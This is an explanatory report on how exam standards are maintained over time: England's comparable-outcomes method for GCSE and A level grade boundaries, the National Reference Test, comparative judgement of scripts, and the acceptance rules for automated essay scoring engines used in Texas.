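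The board faced this choice again for 2026, when new reading and mathematics frameworks were due to replace ones whose trends were more than 30 years old. The arguments for a break were that research on how children learn had advanced as far since 1990 as in the decades before, and that the next opportunity might not come for ten years. Shepard found the case weaker than it looked, because only a small share of the questions would change at first, and the major shift in what schools taught had come with the state standards of 2010. Shepard preferred smaller, more frequent updates, reasoning that comparisons between neighbouring rounds matter more than comparisons across decades. In a memo on maintaining trends, Ho similarly suggests validating them through a "moving window".

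Small updates also work well for most changes in test conditions, because a bridge study can isolate the effect of one change but not of several made together. But even if each update is harmless compared with the previous version, the 2050 test may have little in common with the 2020 test.

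## Setting grade standards by cohort statistics in England

England's main school examinations, GCSEs at 16 and A levels at 18, cannot use anchor questions. The exam boards write new papers every year and publish the old ones, so two years' papers have no secure questions in common. Boards could trial a paper beforehand to learn how hard it is, but they avoid this mainly because the questions could leak, according to Newton's *Maintaining Standards*, a report for the regulator Ofqual. Instead, they mark the scripts first and then set the grade boundaries, the lowest marks that earn each grade. To place a boundary, a board predicts what share of its students should reach the grade.

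The idea goes back to the 1920s. James Crofts, who ran the northern universities' exam board, argued that a large group of candidates changes little in a year, whereas a paper can easily turn out much harder than its writers intended. He concluded that keeping the pass rate steady would usually cause less error than relying on examiners to notice a change in difficulty. Today's method also adjusts for changes in who enters the exam.

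### From earlier results to a grade boundary

Ofqual calls its approach comparable outcomes. Boards judge how strong a group of students is from its earlier results, normally the national tests at the end of primary school for GCSEs, and average GCSE grades for A levels. Ofqual's *Levelling the playing field* (2017) describes the procedure, which amounts to this:

1. Group the students from a reference year by their earlier results, and find the share of each group that reached the grade.
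2. Sort this year's students into the same groups and calculate the share that should reach the grade.
3. Find the mark on the new paper that gives the nearest share.
4. Have senior examiners look at scripts around that mark.
5. Report the result to Ofqual, with reasons if it is too far from the prediction.

The calculation in step 2 is:

predicted share = sum over groups of (group's share of this year's students × share of that group that reached the grade in the reference year)

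The table applies it to two possible cohorts, with only three groups to keep the example short.

| Earlier results | Reached the grade last year | Cohort A | Cohort B |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 95% | 40% of students | 50% of students |
| Middle | 70% | 40% of students | 35% of students |
| Low | 30% | 20% of students | 15% of students |
| Predicted to reach the grade | | 72% | 76.5% |

For Cohort A, the sum is 38 + 28 + 6 = 72. Cohort B has more students with high primary school results, so its prediction is 47.5 + 24.5 + 4.5 = 76.5. If 77.4% of Cohort B score 58 or more on the new paper and 75.9% score 59 or more, the boundary is 59, because 75.9% is closer to the prediction. Any student who scores at least 59 gets the grade, whatever their primary school results.

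If the paper had been three marks harder for everyone, or every marker three marks stricter, the same calculation would have put the boundary at 56. The method therefore corrects for a shift that all raters share. But the boundary would also have been 56 if every student had scored three marks lower because they had learned less. The calculation adjusts for changes in the mix of students and treats any other change in marks as a result of the paper, the marking or the test conditions.

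The prediction can also be wrong for a single board. *The impact of the failure to account for KS2 cohort effects*, from Cambridge Assessment, points out that the prediction uses only each student's own earlier results, although research has found that performance can also depend on the ability of fellow students. Predictions would then be too low for a board that attracts many high-attaining schools.

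### Tolerances and the examiners' part

Ofqual's *Summer 2026 data exchange procedures in England* (2026) sets the usual tolerance at one percentage point for a subject with more than 3,000 matched students (those the board can include in the prediction), two points for 1,001 to 3,000, and three points for 501 to 1,000. The tolerances apply at grades 7 and 4 for GCSEs and grades A and E for A levels. A board may go outside them, but if it does, it must send Ofqual a full technical explanation.

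Small entries get wider tolerances because chance affects their results more. For a group like Cohort A, the share of students reaching the grade has a standard error of about 1.2 percentage points with 1,000 students and 0.1 points with 100,000. In the largest subjects, even a one-point tolerance is therefore far wider than chance requires, which leaves some room for examiners' judgement.

Under Ofqual's *Reviewing GCSE, AS, A level and Level 3 Project outcome data* (2026), examiners had to consider whether work at the predicted boundaries was as good as in summer 2025. Ofqual's *Maintaining standards in summer 2019* explains that examiners find it hard to choose between neighbouring marks because answers to an easier paper tend to look better and two students can reach the same total in very different ways.

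Examiners may recommend a boundary far from the prediction, but Newton writes that they would then face considerable pressure to justify it. Often their only evidence is their own reading of the scripts, the evidence the boards trust least. Their judgement can move a boundary by a mark or two but rarely overturns the prediction.

### Grade inflation and the first students on a new course

One reason for relying on predictions is grade inflation, a rise in grades without a matching rise in attainment. When two neighbouring marks seem equally good as a boundary, examiners tend to choose the lower one to give students the benefit of the doubt. Newton reports a general feeling in the exams industry that this contributed to decades of rising grades. Even slight generosity would add up over the years, like a constant bias in a chain of equatings. Schools Week's *GCSE reforms led to more mock exams,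 report warns* quotes a report that credits comparable outcomes, rather than the switch from modular to end-of-course exams, with tackling grade inflation.

Ofqual also wants to protect the first students to take a reformed course. Their teachers have never taught the new content and there are no past papers to practise on, so marks tend to dip and then recover over several years. This is called the "sawtooth effect" after its shape on a graph. Under comparable outcomes, the first students as a group get the grades they would have been expected to get on the old course.

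Ofqual's *An investigation into the 'Sawtooth Effect' in GCSE and AS/A level assessments* (2016) examined the grade boundaries of more than 1,100 AS and A level units and 450 GCSE units after the reforms of 2010 and 2011. Boundaries rose fairly quickly for three years and more slowly after that. Ofqual estimated that without those rises, the share of students reaching each grade would have grown by about 2% a year for three years and 0.5% a year afterwards.

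Rising boundaries could also mean that papers were getting easier. Ofqual therefore asked examiners in four subjects to rank sets of three scripts from different stages of a course's life, and most rankings broadly matched the pattern in the boundaries. This supports the three-year estimate, though the averages combine subjects with different patterns and the percentages come from simulated mark distributions.

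The study also partly supports critics of the method. Ofqual concluded that gains after the third year were more likely to be real. If so, a method that removes 0.5% a year would hide a real improvement of about 5% over a decade.

Newton argues that the strict rule should lapse. Newton uses the name "comparable outcomes" only for the period during a reform and a couple of years after it, when boards carry standards forward on statistics alone. In later years the predictions are only a starting point, and examiners may depart from them. Most public discussion uses the name for both approaches. Boards used the strict version in 2026 for GCSE French, German and Spanish, which had new courses. Ofqual allowed no tolerance in these subjects, so boards had to explain any grade boundary other than the one closest to the prediction.

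### GCSE English in 2012

The first awards of a new GCSE English led to a court case over the method. Students took the course in units, in January or June, and the exam boards published each unit's grade boundaries after every sitting. Many teachers assumed that the January boundaries would hardly change. But on the lower-tier exam paper from AQA, the largest board, the mark needed for a C rose from 43 out of 80 in January to 53 in June. On one unit from Edexcel, another board, it rose from 55 to 65 out of 96, although the classroom tasks were the same.

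The High Court's judgment in *LB Lewisham & Ors v AQA, Edexcel, Ofqual & Ors* (2013) explains how this happened. Only 766 students submitted the Edexcel unit in January, compared with 24,095 in June, and early entrants may not have been typical. For some units, the boards therefore gave the predictions little weight in January. By June the predictions were much more reliable and showed that the January boundaries had been too generous.

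Teachers' marking was part of the problem. If AQA had kept the January boundary for speaking and listening, more than 86% of students would have got a C on that unit, compared with 67% for English as a whole. AQA's examiners concluded that teachers had marked too generously, and suspected that some had aimed for the published January boundary. This leniency is a form of rater drift, and it was especially hard to check because nobody kept a record of the students' spoken work.

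Edexcel's own examiners had wanted to keep the January boundaries. The officer responsible for recommending boundaries to Ofqual then proposed a compromise of 62 for the disputed unit. Ofqual refused and said it would issue a direction if necessary. Staying within the tolerance would have required a boundary of 67, and the two sides settled on 65.

More than 150 schools, local authorities, teachers and pupils sued. They wanted new grades for 10,000 students, according to SecEd's *GCSE English verdict*. The court dismissed their claims in February 2013. It accepted that the January students had been treated more generously, but found that carrying the error into June would have been unfair to students in other years. The judges blamed the structure of the qualification, and Ofqual's *A week is a long time in education* (2013) also blamed its poor design.

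The judgment established that Ofqual had acted lawfully, but not that every June boundary was right. AQA's principal examiner had suggested a boundary between 44 and 48, but the committee saw only scripts with marks from 50 to 54, the range around the statistical recommendation, so it could not have judged whether a script with 46 marks deserved a C. An Edexcel manager also suggested that resits and more classroom assessment might have made it easier to meet the published criteria. The court found this plausible, but it would not have helped the students, because the aim was to give them the grades they would have got on the old course, however well they did on the new one.

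### Missing examinations and missing primary tests

A prediction gives the number of students who should reach a grade, but not which students. This became a problem in 2020, when the government cancelled examinations because of the pandemic. Schools submitted grades and rankings for their students in each subject. Caroline Ansell, an MP at the time, told constituents that exam boards would adjust the grades with an Ofqual model, which took account of each school's past results and its current students' earlier attainment.

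There were no scripts to mark in 2020, so the model turned each school's expected results into individual grades. A strong student at a school with a poor record could get a lower grade because earlier students had done badly. After protests over the A level results that August, the government let students have the grade their school had submitted if it was higher. Teachers decided the grades in 2021, and results rose steeply in both years.

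Ofqual returned to earlier standards in two stages, in 2022 and 2023. HEPI's *Understanding A level and GCSE results* explains that Ofqual broadly anchored the restored standards to 2019 so that students who had missed lessons would not get lower grades as a group. Newton had argued for such compensation in 2021 but called it partial, because some students had lost far more learning than others and the same grade boundary applies to all of them.

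Because of the pandemic, the government also cancelled the primary school tests of 2020 and 2021, so students who took GCSEs in 2025 and 2026 had no age-11 scores from which exam boards could predict their results. The boards used schools' past results instead. In 2026, each board looked at the 2024 results of the schools that had entered its current students. If 68% of the 16-year-olds at those schools had reached a given grade in a subject in 2024, the board predicted that about 68% would reach it in 2026.

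This accounts for an exam board gaining or losing strong schools, but not for a school whose own intake has changed since 2024. Such changes should mostly cancel out over thousands of schools, though less reliably in subjects with few entries. FFT Education Datalab, which analyses school results, complained that what Ofqual had done in 2025 "remains a mystery". It also noticed an unexpected small rise in top grades that year. Ofqual's *GCSE, level 1 and 2 results 2026 at a glance* (2026) described results as stable overall.

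A level predictions needed a different correction. The 2026 predictions were based on students who took A levels in 2023 and whose GCSEs were graded generously in 2021. A direct comparison of GCSE grades would have made the 2026 candidates look weaker than they were. According to Newton, boards avoid this problem by rescaling earlier results to measure a group's strength relative to its own year.

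### The National Reference Test

That rescaling strengthens the main objection to the method. Even if every primary school in England improved, GCSE predictions would not rise, because each student's score counts only relative to the rest of the year group. Newton accepts that comparable outcomes caps national pass rates. A board can still present evidence of a real improvement, but examination marks provide little of it, since higher marks may only mean an easier paper.

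Ofqual's response is the National Reference Test, which the National Foundation for Educational Research has run every year since 2017. A sample of students takes a one-hour test in English or mathematics a few months before their GCSEs. *National Reference Test results digest 2026* (Burge and Benson, 2026) reports that 6,757 students took the English test and 6,899 took the mathematics test, at about 350 schools for each subject.

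Each subject has eight booklets, and every question appears in two of them. Some questions also serve as anchors between years, and the analysts put all ten years on one scale by concurrent calibration. They then find the ability level that matched each key grade in 2017 and estimate what share of students reached it in every other year. The table shows the results for selected years, with 95% margins of 1.2 to 1.8 points.

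| Year | English, grade 4 level | English, grade 7 level | Mathematics, grade 4 level | Mathematics, grade 7 level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 69.9% | 16.8% | 70.7% | 19.9% |
| 2019 | 66.0% | 16.7% | 73.2% | 22.6% |
| 2023 | 66.1% | 17.5% | 70.1% | 20.0% |
| 2025 | 66.9% | 18.3% | 70.8% | 22.2% |
| 2026 | 66.1% | 17.6% | 71.6% | 23.9% |

In August 2026 Ofqual used the National Reference Test to change grades for the first time. FFT Education Datalab had just predicted that Ofqual would ignore the test again, and asked whether it was still worth running. In its *National Reference Test annual statement 2026* (2026), Ofqual judged the rise in mathematics at grade 7 to be genuine and told boards to set lower boundaries for grades 5 to 9 than they otherwise would have. Whittaker's *GCSE results day 2026* (2026) reported that the share of mathematics results at grade 7 or above rose from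 21.5% to 22.3%.

The evidence for this decision is weaker than the four-point rise since 2017 suggests. The 2017 students were the first to take the new GCSE, so part of the rise is probably the sawtooth effect. Ofqual expected the course to have settled by 2019, and the gain since then is 1.3 points with a standard error of about 0.9, so it could easily be chance. The gain since 2023 is larger, but the 2023 students were graded to the 2019 standard even though fewer of them reached the old grade 7 level. Much of the improvement since then has therefore only brought students back to the level their grades already implied. Ofqual also extended the change down to grade 5, where the test showed no significant rise.

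Ofqual left the English boundaries unchanged because it saw no clear and sustained downward trend. The estimate at grade 4 has fallen by 3.8 points since 2017, also a statistically significant change, and has been below the 2017 figure in every later year. Most of the fall had happened by 2019, and the estimates have since moved up and down. But the record for grade 7 mathematics is no steadier, as it had fallen back to its 2017 level as recently as 2023. Ofqual says its decisions should not depend on the direction of a change, which is hard to reconcile with acting on the rise in mathematics while waiting to act on the fall in English.

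Student effort and marking are both reasons to be cautious about the English figures. The test has no consequences for students, and those who took it in 2026 reported making less effort than those in 2017. Ofqual's modelling suggests that lower effort explains only part of the fall. A single piece of writing provides half of the marks, so the results also depend heavily on how it is marked. Burge and Benson report that the analysts stopped using one reading question as a link because markers had applied a different standard to it in 2026. The analysts' check compares questions with one another, so it would have missed stricter marking across the whole test.

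The test covers only English language and mathematics. In history or biology, a national improvement can raise grades only if examiners convince their board and Ofqual that the scripts are better than the prediction implies.

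## Comparing scripts from different years directly

Examiners' judgement carries little weight in exam grading in England, partly because of how the boards collect it. Usually four to six senior examiners read scripts on three to five marks around the boundary that the statistics recommend, and decide whether each script deserves the grade. In *Improving awarding*, a report for Ofqual, Curcin, Howard and colleagues (2019) point out that this produces few judgements, and that the judgements are not independent because the recommended boundary determines which scripts the examiners see. An alternative is comparative judgement, in which experts see two scripts without their marks and say which is better. A statistical model then uses many such choices to place scripts from both years on one scale.

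### From choices to a scale

The idea comes from the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone, who published a "law of comparative judgement" in 1927. Thurstone assumed that an object makes a slightly different impression each time someone looks at it, and that these impressions form a normal curve around a typical value. The better of two essays wins almost every comparison when they are far apart in quality, but when they are close, the weaker one sometimes makes the stronger impression and wins. The share of wins therefore measures the distance between them. An essay that wins 84% of its comparisons with another is ahead by one standard deviation of the difference between their impressions.

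Most modern studies use a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which gives similar results and is easier to calculate:

P(script 1 beats script 2) = exp(*θ*1 − *θ*2) ÷ [1 + exp(*θ*1 − *θ*2)]

Here *θ* is a script's measure, meaning its quality in logits. Two scripts with equal measures each have a 50% chance of winning. A lead of 1 logit raises a script's chance to 73%, and a lead of 2 logits raises it to 88%. The software finds the measures that best fit all the judges' choices. A chain of comparisons has to connect all the scripts, just as shared papers have to connect raters.

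In comparative judgement, a harsh judge thinks less of both scripts, so the harshness cancels when the judge chooses between them. A shift in standards that all the judges share also cancels, as long as it applies equally to both years' work. Trend rescoring achieves something similar, but it needs a question that appeared in both years. Boards that publish every exam paper are interested in comparative judgement because it doesn't need a repeated question.

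### Moving a grade boundary

Suppose last year's boundary was 60 marks, and scripts on that mark sit at 0.4 on the common scale. For this year's scripts, a regression line relates measures to marks:

measure = 0.08 × mark − 4.2

This year's boundary is the mark at which the measure is also 0.4:

mark = (0.4 + 4.2) ÷ 0.08 = 57.5

The board would round this to 57 or 58. The fall of 2.5 marks combines the effects of harder questions and stricter marking, since both lower the marks of equally good scripts. The method therefore corrects for rater drift without measuring it, provided that typical examiners marked the sampled scripts. *How are standard maintaining activities based on comparative judgement affected by mismarking* (2022) gives an extreme example of this condition failing, in which every sampled script from one exam paper went to an examiner who gave 10 marks too few. The link between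 the exam papers would then be wrong for candidates whose scripts other examiners marked.

In the example, an error of only 0.1 logits in the measure moves the boundary by 1.25 marks. A single comparison also provides little information, because a script that deserves five more marks than another is only 0.4 logits ahead and wins 60% of the time. A review of 49 exercises, cited by Curcin and colleagues, found that a reliability of 0.70 takes 10 to 14 comparisons per script, and 0.90 takes 26 to 37. Reliability here means the share of the variation in measures that comes from real differences between scripts rather than chance.

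### Simplified pairs

A board that only wants a boundary does not need a measure for every script. Benton, Cunningham and colleagues (2020), in *Comparing the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining to statistical equating*, describe a shortcut. Each pair contains one script from each paper, and ideally no script appears twice. The analyst then relates the judges' choices directly to the difference in marks:

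P(new script wins) = 1 ÷ [1 + exp(−(*b*0 + *b*1 × *d*))]

Here *d* is the new script's mark minus the old script's mark, and the software estimates *b*0 and *b*1 from the judges' choices. The two scripts are equally likely to win when *d* = −*b*0 ÷ *b*1. In one example, five judges compared 289 pairs of sociology scripts from papers worth 75 marks, and the scripts were equally likely to win when *d* was −2.6. The new paper was therefore about 2.6 marks harder.

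With the shortcut, judges spend their time on new scripts instead of looking at the same ones repeatedly. In a simulation in *Comparative Judgement for Linking Two Existing Scales*, Benton (2021) found the shortcut more accurate than other ways of linking papers by comparative judgement.

### Precision in the trials

Ofqual's pilots of 2018 and 2019 covered nine courses in four subjects, mostly with 6 to 20 expert judges per exercise. In English language, with about 25 comparisons per script, the reliability of the measures and their correlation with the original marks were both at least 0.9. Some English literature exercises had reliabilities below 0.7. Using only scripts close to the grade boundaries to save time did not produce a convincing scale, as one would expect when the two scripts in most comparisons are almost equally likely to win.

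Researchers at Cambridge then ran 13 pilots of comparative judgement for the exam board OCR. OCR also used the method to help set boundaries on seven papers in autumn 2020, when the usual statistics were unavailable because of the pandemic. *A summary of OCR's pilots of the use of Comparative Judgement* (Benton, Gill and colleagues, 2022) reports the judging time for all 20 exercises and the precision of the 13 pilots, measured by the standard error of the estimated overall difference in difficulty between two papers.

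| Design | Average judging time | Standard error, as % of maximum mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, each script judged many times | 100 hours | 1.9% |
| Rankings, each script judged many times | 47 hours | 1.7% |
| Simplified pairs | 33 hours | 1.5% |
| Simplified rankings | 21 hours | 1.9% |

The simplified designs were about as precise and took much less time. A typical simplified exercise needs about five hours from each of six judges, but a qualification with three papers needs three exercises. *Is one comparative judgement exercise for one exam paper sufficient* (2025) examines whether a board could judge only one of the papers. The board would then have to assume that any improvement in students' work on that paper also appeared on the others.

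For 30 of the 36 boundaries in the pilots, the actual boundary lay within the method's 95% margin, and the other six were at most two marks outside it. This agreement does not show that either method was right, because the boards had set those boundaries largely by comparable outcomes. Predicting no change every time would also have come close, since no boundary had moved by more than three marks between the two years and 12 had not moved at all.

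The margin of error is also wide for live grading. Benton, Gill and colleagues put it at about 4% of the marks either way. If students' marks have a standard deviation of 16% of the maximum, a 4% error near the middle of the distribution changes the grade of about one student in ten. Ofqual usually tolerates one percentage point for a large subject. Errors on separate papers partly cancel, but not enough to bring the overall error within that tolerance.

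Curcin and colleagues suggested that the usual 95% margin might be too strict for this purpose, and that the range covering the middle half of the estimates might be appropriate. That range would make the results look more precise, but the right boundary would lie outside it about half the time, even if nothing else were wrong.

### Whether judges can allow for a harder paper

The method assumes that judges can recognise an ordinary answer to a hard question as equal to a better-looking answer to an easy one. Suppose the new paper is *D* marks harder and the judges allow for a share *c* of the difference. The boundary then falls by *c* × *D* marks when it should fall by *D*. If they ignore difficulty, *c* is 0 and the boundary doesn't move, which is unfair to students who took the harder paper. If they mistake the easier paper for the harder one, *c* is negative and the boundary rises.

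In 1988, Good and Cresswell found signs of such a bias in examinations that had a harder paper for more able students and an easier one for the rest. Examiners gave lower grades than the statistics predicted on the harder papers and higher grades on the easier ones. In 2007, Baird concluded that examiners cannot adequately compensate for the demands of question papers.

Curcin and Lee (2025), in *Evaluating accuracy and bias of different comparative judgment equating methods*, give three reasons to doubt the 1988 evidence. The statistical predictions may have been wrong. The examiners judged scripts one at a time against a grade instead of comparing them with each other. The two papers also differed far more in difficulty and content than papers from consecutive years do. A 2006 Cambridge study that had examiners rank scripts from both kinds of paper found no such bias.

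Benton, Cunningham and colleagues tested the assumption with two GCSE essay questions, one on a Priestley play and one on an Orwell novel. The 145 students who answered both scored 9.3 percentage points lower on the Orwell question. Six judges, who did not know this result, compared 300 pairs of essays. Their choices implied that the Orwell question was 11.9 points harder, with a margin from 6.8 to 17.0. All six chose the Orwell essay more often than not.

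This is the best result in favour of the judges, but it has another possible explanation. The two questions were very similar, and the mark schemes used the same descriptions for the top band. If the Orwell essays had lower marks because their markers were stricter, the judges only had to notice that the essays were better than their marks implied, without allowing for any difference in difficulty between the questions. The trial shows that comparative judgement can link two sets of marks, but it cannot show how much of the gap came from the questions.

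Science papers produced the opposite result. According to *Evaluating the simplified pairs method of standard maintaining using comparative judgement*, the judges did not even identify which paper was harder, possibly because the two papers differed more in content.

Curcin and Lee ran the most careful study, using National Reference Test booklets whose relative difficulty was already known from shared questions. It included 17 exercises with 24 English and 24 mathematics examiners, all of whom had marked the test. In English, the judges' boundaries were within one mark out of 25 of the statistical boundaries on average. But the English booklets were equally hard, so this result doesn't show whether judges can allow for differences in difficulty.

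In mathematics, the average error was about one mark out of 50 when judges saw each script many times, and nearly two marks with simplified pairs. The booklets differed by at most about two marks, so the errors were about as large as the differences the judges were supposed to detect.

Curcin and Lee then looked at the few mathematics boundaries where the booklets differed in difficulty by more than 1.5 marks. When the new booklet was easier, its boundary should have gone up, but the judges' choices moved it down with every method. When the new booklet was harder, simplified pairs gave roughly the right boundary, but the design with repeated comparisons moved it too little. A second group of judges usually reproduced the first group's boundaries to within about a mark, so the judges were fairly consistent even where they were biased.

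The bias would not necessarily build up from year to year. If each year's judges allow for the same share *c*, the errors along a chain of papers add up to:

total error = (1 − *c*) × (difficulty of the latest paper − difficulty of the first paper)

The effects of the papers in between cancel out, so the error depends only on the first and last papers. If difficulty fluctuates around a constant level, so does the error, but if papers become steadily easier, the error keeps growing and grades rise even though students have not improved.

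Judges may also react to features of a script that don't affect its mark. Curcin and colleagues report a chemistry study by Bramley in which scripts with blank answers seemed the equivalent of two marks worse than scripts with the same total but wrong answers instead of blanks. If this year's paper is too long and many students leave the last questions blank, its scripts will look worse than earlier scripts with the same marks, and the judges will set the boundary too high.

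### Adaptive pairing and inflated reliability

Comparing two evenly matched scripts gives more than twice as much information as comparing two where the better script has an 88% chance of winning. Adaptive comparative judgement therefore uses the results so far to pair scripts that seem close in quality. Reported reliabilities are often very high. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 judges compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. *The reliability of adaptive comparative judgment*, from Cambridge Assessment, notes repeated claims that the method is more reliable than conventional marking.

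Bramley ran simulations and concluded that adaptive pairing itself had inflated these figures. The usual reliability formula is:

reliability = (variance of the measures − average squared standard error) ÷ variance of the measures

An average essay might win 7 of its 10 comparisons by luck. If its opponents have an average measure of 0, its own measure is about ln(7 ÷ 3) = 0.85. Under adaptive pairing, some early wins would have brought it stronger-looking opponents, averaging, say, 0.6, and the same seven wins would put it at about 1.45. Unlucky essays move down in the same way, so the measures spread further apart. The standard error is about 0.7 in both cases, because it depends on the number of comparisons and how even they were.

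If all the essays are equally good, the true reliability is zero. With 10 random comparisons per essay, the standard error is about 0.63. Its square and the variance of the measures are both about 0.4, so the formula correctly gives a reliability near zero. If adaptive pairing stretches the scale by 50%, the variance rises to 0.9, and the formula gives (0.9 − 0.4) ÷ 0.9 = 0.56.

A fair estimate of reliability needs evidence that the stretching cannot affect. Researchers can choose the pairs at random beforehand, or have a second group of judges compare the same scripts separately and correlate the two sets of measures, since the second group will not repeat the first group's chance errors. Vitello and Bramley (2017), in *The effect of adaptivity on the reliability coefficient in comparative judgement*, examined the problem with real judges as well as simulations. Comparing every essay in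 a subset with every other one shows how far an adaptive scale has stretched. Even without adaptive pairing, the formula can overstate reliability in small exercises, as it did in a simulation cited by Curcin and colleagues with 10 to 15 judgements per script.

Kimbell's *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement* describes the dispute and the software team's attempt at a remedy. According to *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement* (2024), Digital Assess, which sells one of these systems, responded by making its pairing less adaptive, and No More Marking, the largest such company, stopped investigating an adaptive scheme of its own. The paper also finds that current statistical corrections do not remove the bias.

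In *Adaptive Selection Algorithm and Standard Error Termination Rule in Comparative Judgement*, Gürel, Şahin and colleagues (2025) tested rules for adaptive pairing that stop the judging once standard errors fall to 0.40, 0.35 or 0.30. Such a rule ensures a minimum number of comparisons, but the scale may still have stretched even when the standard error is small.

### AI judges beside human ones

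Comparative judgement can also replace marking. *Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) explores this option, which takes far more work than setting a boundary. If each of 100,000 scripts appeared in 26 paired comparisons, judges would have to make 1.3 million choices, which would take 65,000 hours at three minutes each.

AI judges could do most of this work. No More Marking reports in *AI is uncannily good at judging writing* that AI models made "baffling errors" when it asked them to mark each piece of writing. It then had them compare pairs instead. In a trial described in Schools Week's *Using AI to judge writing could revolutionise assessment*, the AI agreed with 81% of 3,640 human decisions. Disagreements were most common when the two pieces had similar scores. Human judges had agreed with one another 87% of the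 time in the company's previous assessment of 11- and 12-year-olds. No More Marking now puts its AI's agreement with human decisions at 82% to 83%.

The agreement rates for people and AI are hard to compare unless both judged the same pairs, because the rate depends on how close in quality the scripts in each pair are. Two judges will agree on almost every pair if the scripts are far apart and on little more than half if they are nearly equal. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. In *What is Comparative Judgement and why does it work?*, it attributes all the large disagreements so far to human error, which is encouraging if independent reviewers would agree.

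An agreement rate also cannot show whether an AI judge allows for question difficulty. An AI that always favoured scripts from the easier paper could agree with people on most pairs from the same year and still put the boundary between years in the wrong place. Curcin and Lee's design, with booklets of known difficulty, would detect this if AI judges replaced the examiners.

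## Accepting and rechecking automated essay scoring engines

An automated scoring engine is a program that developers train to predict the score a human rater would give. Several American states now use engines to score most of their essays, mainly because human scoring is expensive. When Texas added essays to its reading tests in every grade, officials estimated that scoring them entirely by hand would take four to five times as many raters. This would cost an extra $15 million to $20 million a year, according to The Dallas Morning News' *Dallas ISD asked for rescore of thousands of STAAR tests* (2025).

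### From human scores to an engine

Texas Education Agency's *Texas STAAR RLA Spring 2024 Administration* describes how the state used an engine from the company Cambium Assessment on 24 written questions, eight of them essays:

1. People score a sample of answers to each question from an earlier trial.
2. Cambium trains models for that question on 70% of the sample, using measures of writing quality, such as grammar and sentence variety, and measures of meaning. It uses another 15% to combine the models and keeps the last 15% as held-out papers, which test the engine on answers outside its training.
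3. During the live test, the engine scores the answers, and people score a random 10% without seeing the engine's scores.
4. After the test closes, Cambium retrains the models on some of these new human scores, and the engine scores everything again.
5. People score the answers on which the engine is least reliable, and their scores replace the engine's.

To choose the papers for step 5, Cambium fits a formula that estimates how likely the engine is to match the human score. Cambium sends human raters the tenth of answers least likely to match, along with some unusual ones, such as answers full of words absent from the training sample. In spring 2024, people gave the final score for 28.2% of Texas's 9.7 million answers. ETS added a similar safeguard to its engine, e-rater. Following research by Powers, Burstein and colleagues (2014), later versions flag repetitive essays and send them straight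 to human raters.

Automated scoring engines need new training for new questions. New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) reported that the state went back to human scoring in 2024 because Cambium's engine had not yet been trained on a batch of new writing questions.

### The acceptance rules

Williamson, Xi and Breyer published the most widely used rules for accepting an engine in 2012:

- Quadratic weighted kappa between engine and human scores is at least 0.70.
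- This kappa is no more than 0.10 below the kappa between two human raters.
- The standardised mean difference, which is the engine's average minus the human average, divided by the standard deviation of the scores, is between −0.15 and 0.15.

For subgroups, such as girls or students still learning English, the limit on the standardised mean difference tightens to 0.10.

The ten papers used earlier to illustrate agreement statistics also show how the rules work. Suppose the expert and Rater A are the two human raters, and an engine gives the scores that Rater B gave. The engine's average is 3.1, the expert's is 3.5, and the pooled standard deviation is 1.54.

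| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Kappa at least 0.70 | 0.92 | Pass |
| Fall from human kappa at most 0.10 | 0.91 − 0.92 = −0.01 | Pass |
| Mean difference within 0.15 | (3.1 − 3.5) ÷ 1.54 = −0.26 | Fail |

Only the third rule detects that the engine is too strict. A real test would need far more than ten papers.

Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, criticise the reliance on kappa because the quality of the human scores limits it. If two raters' scores have a correlation of only 0.5, an engine that perfectly predicted the average of a thousand raters would still have a correlation of only √0.5 = 0.71 with any one of them. Their alternative compares the engine with the true score, meaning the average a response would get from very many raters:

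PRMSE = 1 − (average squared error in predicting the true score) ÷ (variance of the true scores)

A PRMSE of 1 means perfect prediction, and 0 means the engine does no better than giving every essay the average score. In the example, the mean squared difference between the two human raters' scores is 0.4, so each rater has an error variance of 0.2. The expert's scores have a variance of 2.25, so the true scores have a variance of 2.05. The engine's mean squared error against the expert is 0.4, of which 0.2 is the expert's own error, leaving 0.2 for the engine. The PRMSE is therefore 1 − 0.2 ÷ 2.05 = 0.90.

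That is high for an engine that is clearly too strict. Casabianca and colleagues found the same insensitivity in real data, where a shift of 0.175 standard deviations in the engine's average lowered PRMSE only from 0.986 to 0.955. PRMSE can improve on kappa, but a programme still needs the rule on average scores.

Casabianca and colleagues also tested how much a low PRMSE changes students' results. On an English test for schoolchildren, they degraded the engine's scores for one question, worth 0 to 2 points, and recalculated the reported scores. With the engine's real scores, 0.7% of students got a different performance level than they did with human scoring. With scores degraded to a PRMSE of 0.46, 3.2% did. On a test half as long, the figures were 1.2% and 10%. They suggest a minimum PRMSE of 0.70, with higher values for short tests or tests where the engine scores several questions. A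 single threshold is therefore a poor guide for a writing test in which one essay provides much of the score.

They mention another question with a kappa of 0.86, a standardised mean difference of 0.01 and a PRMSE of only 0.25. These figures are hard to reconcile, because a kappa of 0.86 with equal averages and spreads should give a PRMSE of at least 0.72. The low value may come from a poor estimate of rater error, which programmes have to calculate from papers with two human scores. In the main data, only 568 of 11,532 students had two human scores.

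### How the Texas engine performed

Texas adopted the 2012 limits, except the tighter limit for subgroups. It added a rule that the engine's exact agreement with human scorers should be no more than 5.25 percentage points below the exact agreement between two human scorers. The table shows kappa between the engine and the human score.

| Papers | Short answers (average) | Essays, conventions | Essays, ideas |
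|---|---|---|---|
| Random 10% | 0.86 | 0.81 to 0.88 | 0.86 to 0.92 |
| Low confidence | 0.61 | 0.38 to 0.67 | 0.51 to 0.76 |

On the random sample, the engine met the state's criteria on every question. For short answers, kappa between human raters averaged 0.82, and the engine's agreement with human raters was slightly higher. This is possible because a model trained on many raters' scores averages out their individual errors. The low figures in the second row support the routing, since the papers sent to people were the ones the engine scored badly.

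The random sample slightly overstates the engine's performance because it includes papers that Cambium had used for retraining. On the held-out papers, one grade 10 question failed. The engine's exact agreement with human scorers on that question was 77.0%, compared with 84.1% between two human scorers.

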